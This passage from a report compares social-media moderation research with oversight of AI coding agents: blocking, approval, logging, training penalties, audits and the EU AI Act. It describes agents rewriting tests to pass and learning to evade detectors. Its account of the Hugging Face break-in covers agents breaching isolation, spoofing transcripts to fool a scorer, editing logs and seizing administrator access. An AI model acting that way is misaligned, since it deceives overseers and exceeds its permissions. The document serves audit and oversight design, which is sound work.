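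For repeat offenders, who also got the one-day suspension, the 28-day reduction was 0.277. The interval runs from 0.07 to 0.48 and includes the figure for first-time offenders, so the study doesn't show whether the suspension had any additional effect.

Deletion also affected other people. In threads that had 20 comments or fewer at the time, it led to 0.95 fewer hidden or deleted comments later, compared with an average of about 1.5 in threads just below the threshold. Leaving out the original author's comments hardly changed the result (0.88). In longer threads, the effect was not significant. The other participants received no warning and saw no sign that Facebook had deleted anything, so deterrence can't explain their behavior. The more likely reason is that they no longer had a violent comment to respond to.

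Deletion and the warning always came together, so the study can't show which changed commenters' behavior. Facebook had also usually hidden the comments just below the deletion threshold, so the study compares deleting with hiding. The effect of deletion compared with doing nothing could be larger.

Another weakness of the outcome measure is that it counts only the violations Facebook caught. An author who learned to phrase threats so that the classifier missed them would look the same as one who stopped making them. Developers have the same problem when a detector raises fewer alarms during training, because the model may have stopped breaking the rules or learned to avoid detection.

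### Hiding posts without telling anyone

Hiding comments made no significant difference to their authors' behavior, and the intervals are narrow enough to make a large effect unlikely. In the first week, hiding could plausibly have prevented at most 0.011 violations per author, about a tenth of the estimate for deletion. Most authors probably never noticed that Facebook had hidden their comment. But hidden comments had lower scores than deleted ones, and hiding might affect people who post more extreme comments differently.

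Hiding could still improve behavior indirectly if people write fewer offensive posts when they see fewer. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) tested this in two randomized trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods. In each trial, the site hid offensive content from half of the 100,000 users and showed everything to the other half.

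In the first trial, the site hid a comment only after a user had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would probably remove it. Many people had already read the comment by then, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the second trial, a classifier scored posts and comments as soon as someone wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither trial found a significant change in how often people visited, how much they wrote or how much offensive content they produced.

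The similar results at 12% and 95% suggest that the weak filter did not cause the first trial's result. But offensive comments were so rare that even a large change would have been hard to detect. Users in the first trial wrote an average of about 0.01 offensive comments in a month. Grüning and Katsaros could reliably detect only changes of at least 0.02 standard deviations, which for offensive comments is roughly half the average, so they could have missed a reduction of a third.

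The trials also measured the people who no longer saw offensive posts, not the people whose posts the site hid. Only the Facebook study gives direct evidence of how people respond when their own posts are hidden.

### Whether the removal or the warning changes behavior

People who post something abusive may calm down afterwards even if no moderator steps in. In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) used the delay before moderators act to separate this from the effect of removal. They studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people argue about a stated opinion. Its moderators had removed 22,788 comments, about 40% of them more than two hours after they were posted.

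Some people kept commenting during the delay before removal. The researchers compared each person's last comment before the removal with their first one after it. The control group was similar commenters at the same point in time whose own bad comments were still waiting for removal. If people were simply calming down, both groups would improve equally.

Only authors whose comments moderators had just removed broke fewer rules, both in the same discussion (1,139 pairs of authors) and in others (775 pairs). Their swearing didn't change significantly compared with the control group. It did fall in a simpler before-and-after comparison, so the drop probably came from people calming down. The removal may have taught authors which rules the moderators would enforce without making them more polite.

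This result covers one comment after each removal, and only for people who stayed in the community. People whose content was removed were more likely to leave than other members. Removals also usually came with a public explanation and instructions for appealing, and repeated removals led to a ban, so this study doesn't separate the effect of deletion from that of the warning either.

An earlier experiment suggests that a warning can work on its own. Grüning and Katsaros describe a randomized trial in which Twitter asked people to reconsider an offensive reply before sending it. Twitter removed nothing, but people sent fewer such replies at the time and wrote fewer offensive tweets later.

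For another Twitter experiment, Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, collected 6,000 tweets, nearly all containing slurs about disability, and reported a random half of them to Twitter. Reporting made removal 66% more likely, but the users who wrote the tweets posted about as much hate as before. The people they had replied to in those tweets spent about 10% more time on the site.

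The 66% increase is only 1.4 percentage points because Twitter rarely removed such tweets. If removal halved an author's hateful posts, this increase would lower the average for the reported group by 0.7%. Twitter also penalized some accounts in ways the experiment couldn't observe. In 6.6% of reported cases, it confirmed a violation without any visible sanction. If all of those cases led to hidden penalties that worked as well as removal, the average would fall by about 4%. The measured fall was 1.8%, which was not statistically significant. This result is compatible with either no effect or a strong effect on the few people Twitter punished.

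#### Who gives the explanation

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million moderation messages on Reddit. People whose posts a bot had removed were more likely to keep posting without further removals than people who heard from a human moderator. Posting dropped most after messages from a shared moderator-team account. In routine cases, people broke the rules again less often after longer explanations and after messages that addressed them directly, but both could have the opposite effect after serious violations.

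These messages were not randomly assigned, and bots probably handle more of the simple violations, such as a badly formatted title, which are easy to correct. Zhou and colleagues also define compliance as continuing to post without having unusually many more posts removed, so someone who got better at avoiding detection would count as compliant.

How people respond also depends on whether they think the decision was fair. Srinivasan and colleagues cite research on temporary Wikipedia blocks in which perceived fairness helped explain how people behaved after their block ended.

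### Stopping a post before it appears

Moderators can also intervene while a person is still writing. The Reddit community AskReddit, for example, requires every title to end in a question mark. If the mark is missing, a feature called Post Guidance shows a message and blocks the post until the author adds it.

*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2025) tested the feature on 97,616 people in 33 communities. Reddit randomly gave it to half the people who opened the page for writing a post, and the researchers followed each person for 28 days.

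| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 | −5.7% |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 | −13.0% |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 | +5.8% |

Automatic removals fell by 34.9% and reports from other users by 9.4%. Part of the fall in automatic removals is only a change in timing. Moderators often gave Post Guidance and the removal software similar rules, so Post Guidance caught some posts that the software would have removed later.

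The increase in posts that stayed up is more informative, because stopping bad posts would not by itself have raised that number. Some people must have corrected posts that moderators would otherwise have removed. The increase is modest, with an interval from 0.6% to 11.2%. Posters' activity in the community didn't change significantly.

Others may have used the messages to get around the rules. Among people who submitted at least one post, removals by human moderators were 17.7% higher with Post Guidance. The researchers suggest that some people changed a few words to pass the automatic check without fixing the problem. But the feature also led some people to give up without submitting anything, and this comparison leaves them out. Those who remained contributed on 29.5% more days than people without the feature, so they may have had more posts removed partly because they posted more.

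Post Guidance stayed on for the whole experiment, so nobody measured whether people would still follow the rules without it. Könighofer and colleagues did test their Snake agents without shields, and most of those trained with one had learned little about safety.

#### Waiting for a moderator's approval

Facebook group leaders can require their approval before any post appears. In *Post Approvals in Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) analyzed 233,402 groups. They matched the 8,767 that turned this setting on during the study with similar groups that didn't.

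Published posts fell from about 80 a day to 30, partly because leaders approved only about 63% of submissions in an average group. Members also tried to post less, with attempts falling from 76 a day just after the change to 58 four weeks later. In half of the groups, leaders took more than 2.7 hours on average to accept a post. The study can't show whether the posts members stopped submitting were mostly bad ones or whether the wait discouraged everyone.

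The share of posts that members reported fell from 0.75% to 0.10% in groups that turned on approvals, and from 0.78% to 0.60% in the matched groups. Leaders often turned approvals on just after a surge in trouble, which might have passed anyway. But the matched groups had a similar recent history, so surges passing on their own can explain only part of the difference.

Reviewing posts raised the share of leaders' time in the group spent on moderation tools from about 25% to 45%. Their total time returned to normal within four weeks on average, but leaders of the largest groups spent more time, and groups with post approvals also tended to appoint more leaders.

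These leaders rejected more than a third of the posts they saw, whereas the Claude Code users approved 97% of requests. Rejecting a stranger's post has no downside for a group leader, while a programmer who refuses a request delays their own work. Bad posts were probably also much more common than dangerous commands.

### Removing a post after people have seen it

Deletion limits harm only if it comes before most people have seen the post. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, tracked posts from news and entertainment pages on Facebook and built a model to predict the engagement (likes, shares and comments) each would eventually receive. For each post that disappeared, they compared the predicted engagement with what the post had already received.

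Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* describes a study of 2.6 million posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian from summer 2023. A typical post got half of its engagement within three hours, and posts got 83.5% within 48 hours. Removal prevented only 24% to 30% of the predicted engagement. Northeastern says posts had already reached at least three-quarters of their audience, but the figures imply 70% to 76%, and they measure engagement rather than views.

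The researchers checked English pages every six hours and the others every two hours. A post that Facebook deleted within minutes would often have been missing from the data, so the estimate describes slower removals, not Facebook's moderation as a whole. The researchers also didn't determine why each post disappeared, though Edelson said most were spam.

The top 1% of English posts received 58% of all engagement, so moderators could prevent more harm by reviewing fast-spreading posts first than by reviewing posts in the order they arrive.

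### Rewording posts and moving elsewhere

People who know a site has blocked their message often reword it and try again. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) documents players of the online game platform who saw the filter mask a word, then resent it with altered spelling or extra punctuation. The masking showed them which word to change. These examples don't show how common the behavior is.

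Whole communities can also adapt. Srinivasan and colleagues recount that Instagram blocked searches for 17 tags that promoted eating disorders. Variants then appeared, which people used more than the originals and attached to more harmful content. The timing suggests evasion, though the community might have invented some of the new tags anyway.

People who use coded wording to avoid detection also risk being misunderstood. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested seven language models on COVID-19 misinformation disguised to increasing degrees. The more heavily disguised the wording, the less often the models detected it and the less well they understood it. This limits how much a person can disguise a message and still reach a wide audience. The study didn't test human readers, who might understand their own community's slang better than the models did.

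Kominers and Shapiro conclude from an economic model of moderation that a moderator can robustly change the outcome only by removing information, because senders can adjust to gentler measures.

#### What happens after a ban

A ban may also send people to another site. *The Great Ban* (2024) found that after Reddit closed many communities at once, a considerable share of their toxic users left. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average and much less active. Most of the improvement on Reddit therefore came from people leaving or posting less rather than becoming more polite.

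*The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media (2023)* followed people from Twitter to Gettr, a smaller network, and found that users banned from Twitter were five times as active on Gettr as similar users. The ban may not be the reason, because people who get banned may be more active wherever they go.

Moving elsewhere can also affect the original site. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms (2022)* compared people's behavior with their own earlier behavior and found that those who joined a fringe site became more antisocial on Reddit, increasingly so with time and activity. The comparison left out people who posted under different names on the two sites.

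Even so, *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) looked beyond the sites that banned influencers and found that they received less attention overall. Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, found that banning a radical community on Reddit increased participation in a forum for people trying to leave the movement. Quarantining a community, a softer measure, had no such effect.

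Researchers disagree more about how to value these findings than about the findings themselves. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation? (2020)* discusses whether halving a community's posting would be desirable if each member became 10% more toxic. Total toxicity would fall by 45%, but a smaller and angrier group might be more dangerous offline.

### Wrongful removals

Large platforms also remove many posts that break no rule. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was removing millions of items a day in December 2024. In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it estimated that one or two of every ten of these removals may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks.

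In January 2025, Meta stopped looking for many less serious violations and waited for users to report them instead. It also switched off some inaccurate detectors, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. By the end of March, it reported half as many mistakes in the United States. By Meta's measure, bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%.

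A platform can halve its mistakes without becoming more accurate if it removes half as many posts. If it removes 1,000 posts and 85% of the removals are correct, it makes 150 mistakes. If it removes 500 posts with the same precision, it makes 75. Social Media Today raised this objection to Meta's reported reduction in mistakes, and Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that Meta had not explained how it calculated the reduction. Spam removals alone fell from 730 million to 366 million between the two quarters.

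Meta later began publishing precision, which doesn't depend on the number of removals in this way. It estimates precision by having reviewers relabel a sample of removed content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures are better than the December 2024 estimate of 80% to 90%, but Meta may not have measured the same set of removals.

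Meta also points out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. That figure would be small even with a poor detector, because the company removes less than 1% of content. The one-in-ten error rate is more relevant to a person whose post is removed.

Precision doesn't measure how much harmful content stays up. Violent and graphic content on Facebook had reached 0.20–0.21% by mid-2026, about three times the level of late 2024. Meta attributes the most recent rise to world events. It also changed how reviewers label samples between those dates, so it's unclear from these figures how much of the increase came from weaker enforcement.

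Enforcement mistakes may also affect the people a rule is meant to help. Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues found in *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* that Facebook's rules against vaccine misinformation also led it to remove pro-vaccine posts, and that overall engagement with anti-vaccine content did not fall.

### What carries over to AI agents

The lasting effect of Facebook's warnings depends on people remembering them, which they can still do three weeks later. A deployed model keeps nothing from a block once the session ends, so the finding doesn't apply across sessions.

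Some agents do keep notes that the program loads into later sessions. An agent that had noted "edits to the tests folder are refused" would have roughly the same information as a warned Facebook user. It might repair the tax function, or it might use a script to change the tests. We can't predict which from studies of people, because people also worry about losing their account.

Training the model on its refused actions is closer to deletion with a warning, except that the penalty doesn't tell the model which rule it broke. The Twitter trial and Post Guidance suggest that explanations help people, and explanations also helped the models in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, so a penalty may be a poor equivalent of a moderator's warning.

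The way Reddit users respond to Post Guidance is probably the best model for how an agent might respond within a session. The feature tells the author which rule a post breaks while there is still time to fix it, and a well-worded denial can do the same for an agent. The main difference is that posting is voluntary. Many Reddit users reacted by not posting, but an agent has a task to finish and may try another route instead. Agents will therefore probably abandon fewer attempts and try more workarounds than Reddit users did.

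The finding about hiding also applies to agents, for the simpler reason that nobody can learn from a response they don't notice. But an agent might notice more often than a person does. If a program silently discards an agent's edit, the agent may discover this when it next reads the file and try again.

The harm from acting late is the same whether a person or an agent broke the rule, but agents can act faster than people, which leaves less time for review.

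Resentment at unfair decisions comes mostly from the people who use the agent. After too many false alarms, a programmer may switch to a different tool or turn the checks off, as some Claude Code users do, but the model won't leave for another platform. The studies of fairness and migration are therefore more useful for predicting how users will react than how the agent will.

Evasion may be easier for agents than for people. Someone who disguises a post can only go so far, because readers still need to understand it. A coding agent that writes code just to pass a particular test doesn't have this limit, because the test program only checks the answer. A workaround that succeeds in one session is also likely to appear in many others without any contact between them, because copies of a model share the same weights. People differ from one another, so a trick has to spread from person to person.

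## What each response leaves in the record

Facebook couldn't tell from its records whether a warned user had stopped making threats or had only learned to evade the classifier. Someone who audits an AI agent months later faces a similar problem. The auditor wants to know what the agent attempted, what took effect, whether the company responded correctly, and whether the agent would do the same again. How much the auditor can establish depends on whether the company blocked, flagged or penalized the behavior.

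### The missing outcome of a blocked action

If a program logs the requests it blocks, the auditor can see what the agent attempted and which rule stopped it. But nobody can see what the action would have done. Suppose a classifier stops the coding agent from deleting a folder of old invoices. If the folder held only duplicates, the block was a mistake, but nothing happens afterward to reveal it. Wrongly allowing the deletion would eventually produce evidence, such as a customer whose invoice is missing.

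Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the true answer for a case, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing the problem for machine learning in 2017. They showed that the outcomes of people's existing decisions give only limited information about how different decisions would have turned out.

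*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses the common example of a judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Only released defendants can fail to appear in court, so they are the only defendants researchers can use to check a tool that predicts failures to appear.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as

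Y = Z × Y\*

For an agent, Y\* could be 1 if an action would cause harm and 0 if it wouldn't, and Z is 1 if the action ran and 0 if the program blocked it. Y is the recorded harm, which is 0 for every blocked action, whatever Y\* was. The records therefore can't show whether a blocked action would have caused harm, and a company would be wrong to assume either that all its blocked actions were harmless or that every block prevented an incident.

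Researchers can sometimes estimate the missing outcomes from similar cases that went ahead. To do this, they usually need records of everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. But a judge may notice something in court that nobody writes down, and a programmer may reject an approval request because of something that isn't in the records. Classifiers are easier to audit in this respect because the program can save everything the classifier read.

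The estimates also require that every kind of case had some chance of going ahead. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely realistic, because some cases are so clear that decision-makers always decide them the same way. A fixed deny rule gives the cases it covers no chance of going ahead. If it blocks every edit to the tests folder, the auditor has no similar edits that ran to compare with the blocked ones.

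### 1,745 blocks without a label

Even a detailed log of blocks can fail to show whether they were correct. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that blocks actions an agent couldn't undo. The paper tests it on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with six language models as agents. Before each action that changes something, the gate checks hand-written rules for which tools can reverse which others. It gives the best way to undo the action a score from 0 to 1, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80 or there is no way to undo it.

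The gate blocked 1,745 actions and recorded a reason for each. In 910 cases, it found no way to reverse the action. In 833, the action would have had an effect outside the system, such as sending an email, and in the other 2 the search reached its depth limit. An auditor can trace a refusal to a particular rule and check whether that rule is sensible.

But nobody independently labeled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless, or checked whether the customer had asked for them. In the shop, the gate mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers often have good reason to request. Kang and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to determine from the log how many blocks were wrong or how much harm the blocking prevented.

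The study instead measured how well the agents completed their tasks. Average scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. In the shop, the score of GPT-OSS-120B, one of the strongest models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213, which suggests that many of its blocked actions were legitimate. But tasks can also fail for other reasons, so the drop doesn't measure how many blocks were wrongful.

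Higher scores don't prove that the gate refused the right changes either. For one model on the airline tasks, the full gate raised the score by 0.080, while a version that refused almost every change raised it by 0.087. The gate may have helped this model just by stopping it from making many changes.

### What a flag adds

A logged action has already run, so its record can include the request, the result and the verdict of anyone who reviewed it. When a person approves a request, its record can include the same information. A rejected request has no result, so a mistaken rejection is as hard to prove as a mistaken block.

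The software should record the verdict and the outcome separately. Suppose the programmer approves the change from 120 to 100 and the shop then undercharges its customers. An auditor who sees both facts can tell that the approval was a mistake. If only the approval were recorded, the edit would look legitimate.

Labels are selective here too, because reviewers mostly read what the detector flagged. If the reviewers judged correctly, the auditor can use their verdicts to calculate the detector's precision, but can't learn anything from them about the violations it missed.

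### Looking for evidence of a penalty

A penalty changes the model's weights, but nobody can currently read the weights to check whether the model has learned a particular rule. An auditor has to rely on the developer's training logs and on tests of the model.

The training logs should show which attempts the detector flagged, how much reward each one lost and how the rate of violations changed. An auditor can use them to confirm that the developer applied the penalty, but not that it worked. To test whether it worked, the auditor needs to give the same tasks to the versions of the model from before and after the training.

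Suppose the earlier model overwrites tests in 100 of 1,000 tasks and the later one in 10. Something in the training evidently reduced the behavior, but it might not have been the penalty. Practice at repairing code could also have made cheating less useful. To separate the two effects, the developer would have to train another copy the same way but without the penalty. This is expensive for a large model, so auditors will probably often have to settle for the simpler comparison.

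Even thorough training logs and tests from the developer can't show what the agent did for a particular customer. If the shop wants to know who changed a test last Tuesday, it needs its own log.

### Keeping some detectors out of training

Developers are likely to point to a falling number of alarms as evidence that a penalty worked. Ignoring false alarms, that number is

alarms = violations × share of violations that the detector catches

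Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 100 violations in 1,000 attempts, so it raises 90 alarms. After the model is trained with a penalty for alarms, the detector raises only 9. The model may be committing only 10 violations, of which the detector still catches 90%, or it may still be committing 100 in a form that the detector catches only 9% of the time. The penalty rewards both changes, so an auditor can't tell from the alarm count alone which one occurred.

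The remedy is to keep at least one detector out of training and use it only for measurement. Developers shouldn't use its output in the reward or to decide which examples to drop. They should also avoid using it repeatedly to choose between versions of a model. If they train twenty versions and release the one with the fewest alarms, they may have picked the one whose violations this detector is worst at catching.

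The reserved detector should work differently from the one used in training, since even the separate judges in Wong and colleagues' experiments lost accuracy. Unseen tests, for example, depend only on what the code does when it runs, so persuasive comments can't affect them. Developers should still check any detector periodically against human-labeled examples from the current model.

If a developer has only one good detector, using it in training may improve the model more than keeping it for measurement would, but nobody will then have an equally good way to measure the improvement.

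### What a log entry should contain

The table shows a useful entry for the invoice project, assuming that a classifier flagged the edit and a programmer reviewed it.

| Field | Example | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Action and time | Change the expected total in a test file from 120 to 100, at 14:32:07 | What the agent attempted, and in what order |
| Context | The programmer's instructions and the test results the agent had seen | Whether the user had permitted the edit |
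| Rule and detector version | "Do not edit existing tests", classifier version 3.2 | Whether the same detector gives the same answer again |
| Score | 0.91, with a threshold of 0.80 | How a different threshold would have changed the result |
| Response | Held for approval | Whether the action could take effect before review |
| Reviewer | The programmer's name, verdict and reason | Who decided, and whether they had the authority |
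| Outcome | Edit rejected, file unchanged, tax function repaired | What actually happened afterwards |

It is easy to forget to record which version of the rules and settings each run used. Kang and colleagues did not archive these identifiers, so they can't verify that their runs were equivalent. They also built one version of their gate that asks the user for consent and another that only logs. The archived results for these versions conflicted with the table in the submitted paper, and the detailed records that could have resolved the conflict were missing, so they withheld the comparison between blocking, asking and logging.

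The context is probably the hardest field to keep, since it can contain customers' data or passwords. A company can store it separately and give fewer people access. If the company doesn't keep the context, an auditor may be unable to tell whether an agent's deletion was authorized, because authorized and unauthorized deletions can use the same command.

### Random audits of allowed and blocked actions

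Even a complete log isn't enough to calculate the detector's error rates, because someone has to decide which actions broke a rule. An auditor can estimate both rates by having people label random samples of the allowed and blocked actions.

Suppose an agent attempts 100,000 actions in a month and the classifier blocks 500. All the figures here are invented.

| | Total actions | Actions audited | Violations found | Estimated violations in total |
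|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 500 | 200 | 40 | 100 |
| Allowed | 99,500 | 2,000 | 2 | About 100 |

Each audited block represents 2.5 blocked actions, and each audited allowed action represents about 50. The classifier therefore caught about 100 of 200 violations, a false negative rate of 50%. It also blocked about 400 of 99,800 permitted actions, a false positive rate of 0.4%. Estimating the false negative rate required the sample of allowed actions.

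The 50% is very uncertain because it depends on only two violations among the allowed actions. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed is about 12 to 360, so the false negative rate could be from about 11% to 78%.

Auditors can learn more from the same 2,000 reviews by using more of them on actions that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 1,500 of the allowed actions had such scores, and the auditor reviews 500 of them and finds 30 violations. The estimate for all 1,500 is then 90, with an interval of roughly 60 to 130. The other 1,500 reviews are a sample of the 98,000 actions with low scores. Even if the auditor finds no violations in that sample, the low-scoring group could still contain about 200. The auditor can't leave this group out, because an agent that has learned to evade the detector would produce violations there.

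A person can often label a blocked action without running it, by judging from the context whether the user authorized it. To find out whether the action would have done damage, the company can run it in a disposable copy of the project. It can also let through a small random share of blocked actions whose effects are easy to undo. Every such action then has some chance of producing an outcome, which it wouldn't have under a fixed deny rule. Reviewers should give their own verdict before they see the detector's.

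### Reconstructing the Hugging Face break-in

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much outsiders can learn from good records. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They also had 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other.

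These records let the investigators estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning also gave evidence of their motives. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed interest in how the evaluation scored them, according to a language model's classification that METR didn't have time to check carefully. The reasoning showed that agents often knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

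#### Checking that the records were complete

METR used its two separate sources to test whether transcripts were missing. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It found the exact action for 93 and identified the likely agent for six more.

OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When it repeated METR's tracing on a larger sample of messages, it found that the first set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then provided a much larger set, selected with a simple search for any agent that had used the board.

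#### Gaps and altered transcripts

Some activity was still missing because the agents' working environments sometimes reset, which erased recent parts of their transcripts, and because other transcripts ended early. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by running a command that prints the date. METR checked this method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

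The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such false entries. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones.

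Agents also edited log files within their reach. This didn't affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those through a separate mechanism. The message board was less secure, because agents had gained administrator access to the system hosting it by the time OpenAI copied it on July 20. METR thinks they probably didn't alter the messages but can't rule it out. Companies should therefore store logs where the agent has no permission to write, and copy them out continuously.

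METR found no sign that the agents had tried to falsify their written reasoning. It suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning. If so, the reasoning was useful evidence for the same reason that a detector is useful when it is kept out of training.

#### What the investigation couldn't establish

The investigators couldn't run new tests on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behavior and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The transcripts therefore show what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but not whether an earlier penalty had failed or had taught them to cheat differently.

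METR also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model sometimes made errors or described malicious acts too charitably. METR found no deliberate deception but isn't confident it would have noticed any.

OpenAI reports that it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings of its own investigation. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

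### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some record-keeping, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants. An agent that repairs a shop's invoicing program would not normally count as high-risk.

Three articles matter most here:

- Article 12 requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* says that the logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.
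- Article 14 covers human oversight. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output.
- Article 26 applies to organizations that use high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* says that they must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months.

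None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. They were due to start for many systems on August 2, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

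Some systems will have even longer to comply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Annex III systems on the market before the 2027 date will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if no one modifies them.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind most agents, already apply, and enforcement began in August 2026. They bind the companies that develop the models, so they don't require a shop to log what its coding agent does.

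When the high-risk duties start, a company could have the required people and logs and still be unable to show that its oversight works. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organizational chart is not evidence of oversight. It recommends documenting who reviews the system, what they can decide, what triggers an intervention and how they escalate a problem. It also notes that the duty to keep logs covers only logs the company controls, so a company whose supplier holds the logs should arrange access in advance.

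Six months may also be too short. In August, Anthropic found the fourth incident in its cybersecurity evaluations by reading transcripts from January. A company that deleted its records after six months would no longer have had those transcripts.

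## Matching the response to the rule

The shop in the invoice example can block an action, ask for approval or log it. The company that trained the coding agent can also penalize an action in training. One way to choose is to compare the expected costs of blocking, asking for approval and logging while the agent is working, and then decide separately whether to add a penalty in training.

### The cost of allowing, blocking and reviewing

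The comparison uses five numbers:

- p is the probability that an action is prohibited, given what the detector found.
- H is the harm if a prohibited action runs and nobody corrects it.
- B is the cost of blocking a permitted action.
- c is the cost of one review.
- s is the share of the harm that a review after the action can undo.

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | pH |
| Block | (1 − p)B |
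| Log and review | c + p(1 − s)H |

Blocking an action causes a loss only if the action was permitted. Reviewing it afterward always causes a loss of c, plus any irreversible harm if the action was prohibited.

Suppose H = 20, B = 5, c = 2 and s = 0.8, measured in minutes of a programmer's time. Allowing then costs 20p, blocking costs 5 − 5p and reviewing costs 2 + 4p. Allowing and reviewing cost the same at p = 0.125, and reviewing and blocking cost the same at p = 1/3. The shop should therefore allow the action if p is below 12.5%, flag it for review if p is between 12.5% and 33%, and block it if p is higher. In general, flagging becomes cheaper than allowing at

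p = c / (sH)

and blocking becomes cheaper than flagging at

p = (B − c) / (B + (1 − s)H)

The detector in the first section raised 288 alarms, of which 90 were correct, so p is about 31% for an action that triggers an alarm. The shop would lose 1,800 minutes by letting all 288 actions run, 990 by blocking them and 936 by reviewing them. Reviewing is only slightly better than blocking. If a review could undo 75% of the harm instead of 80%, the shop would lose 1,026 minutes by reviewing, and blocking would be better. For an action without an alarm, p is about 0.1%, so the shop should allow it.

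The middle range is an old idea in statistics. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a rule that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that can decline to answer. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of 0.2, the classifier should decline whenever the probability of a positive case is between 20% and 80%. Reviewing an agent's action after it has run is less useful than declining to answer, because the reviewer may be unable to undo any harm the action caused.

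### When nobody can undo the harm

If s = 0, reviewing costs 2 + 20p, which is always 2 more than allowing, so the shop should block actions with a p above 20% and allow the rest. With the costs above, reviewing is the cheapest option for some values of p only if s is more than 0.5.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the Federal Reserve system, reach a similar conclusion in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They prove that neither detection nor attempts at reversal can replace prevention when harm is irreversible. Most of this result follows from their assumption that review can't intercept the irreversible action.

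A review that comes too late to undo a harm can still help prevent another. A reviewer can't retrieve a leaked file but may find the gap that let it out. If a review has a cost of 2 and a 20% chance of exposing a fault that would otherwise cause one more harm of 20, it prevents 4 in harm on average, which is more than its cost.

Approval can prevent irreversible harm because the reviewer decides before the action runs. Let r be the share of prohibited actions that the reviewer refuses. Ignoring delays and mistaken refusals, approval costs

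c + p(1 − r)H

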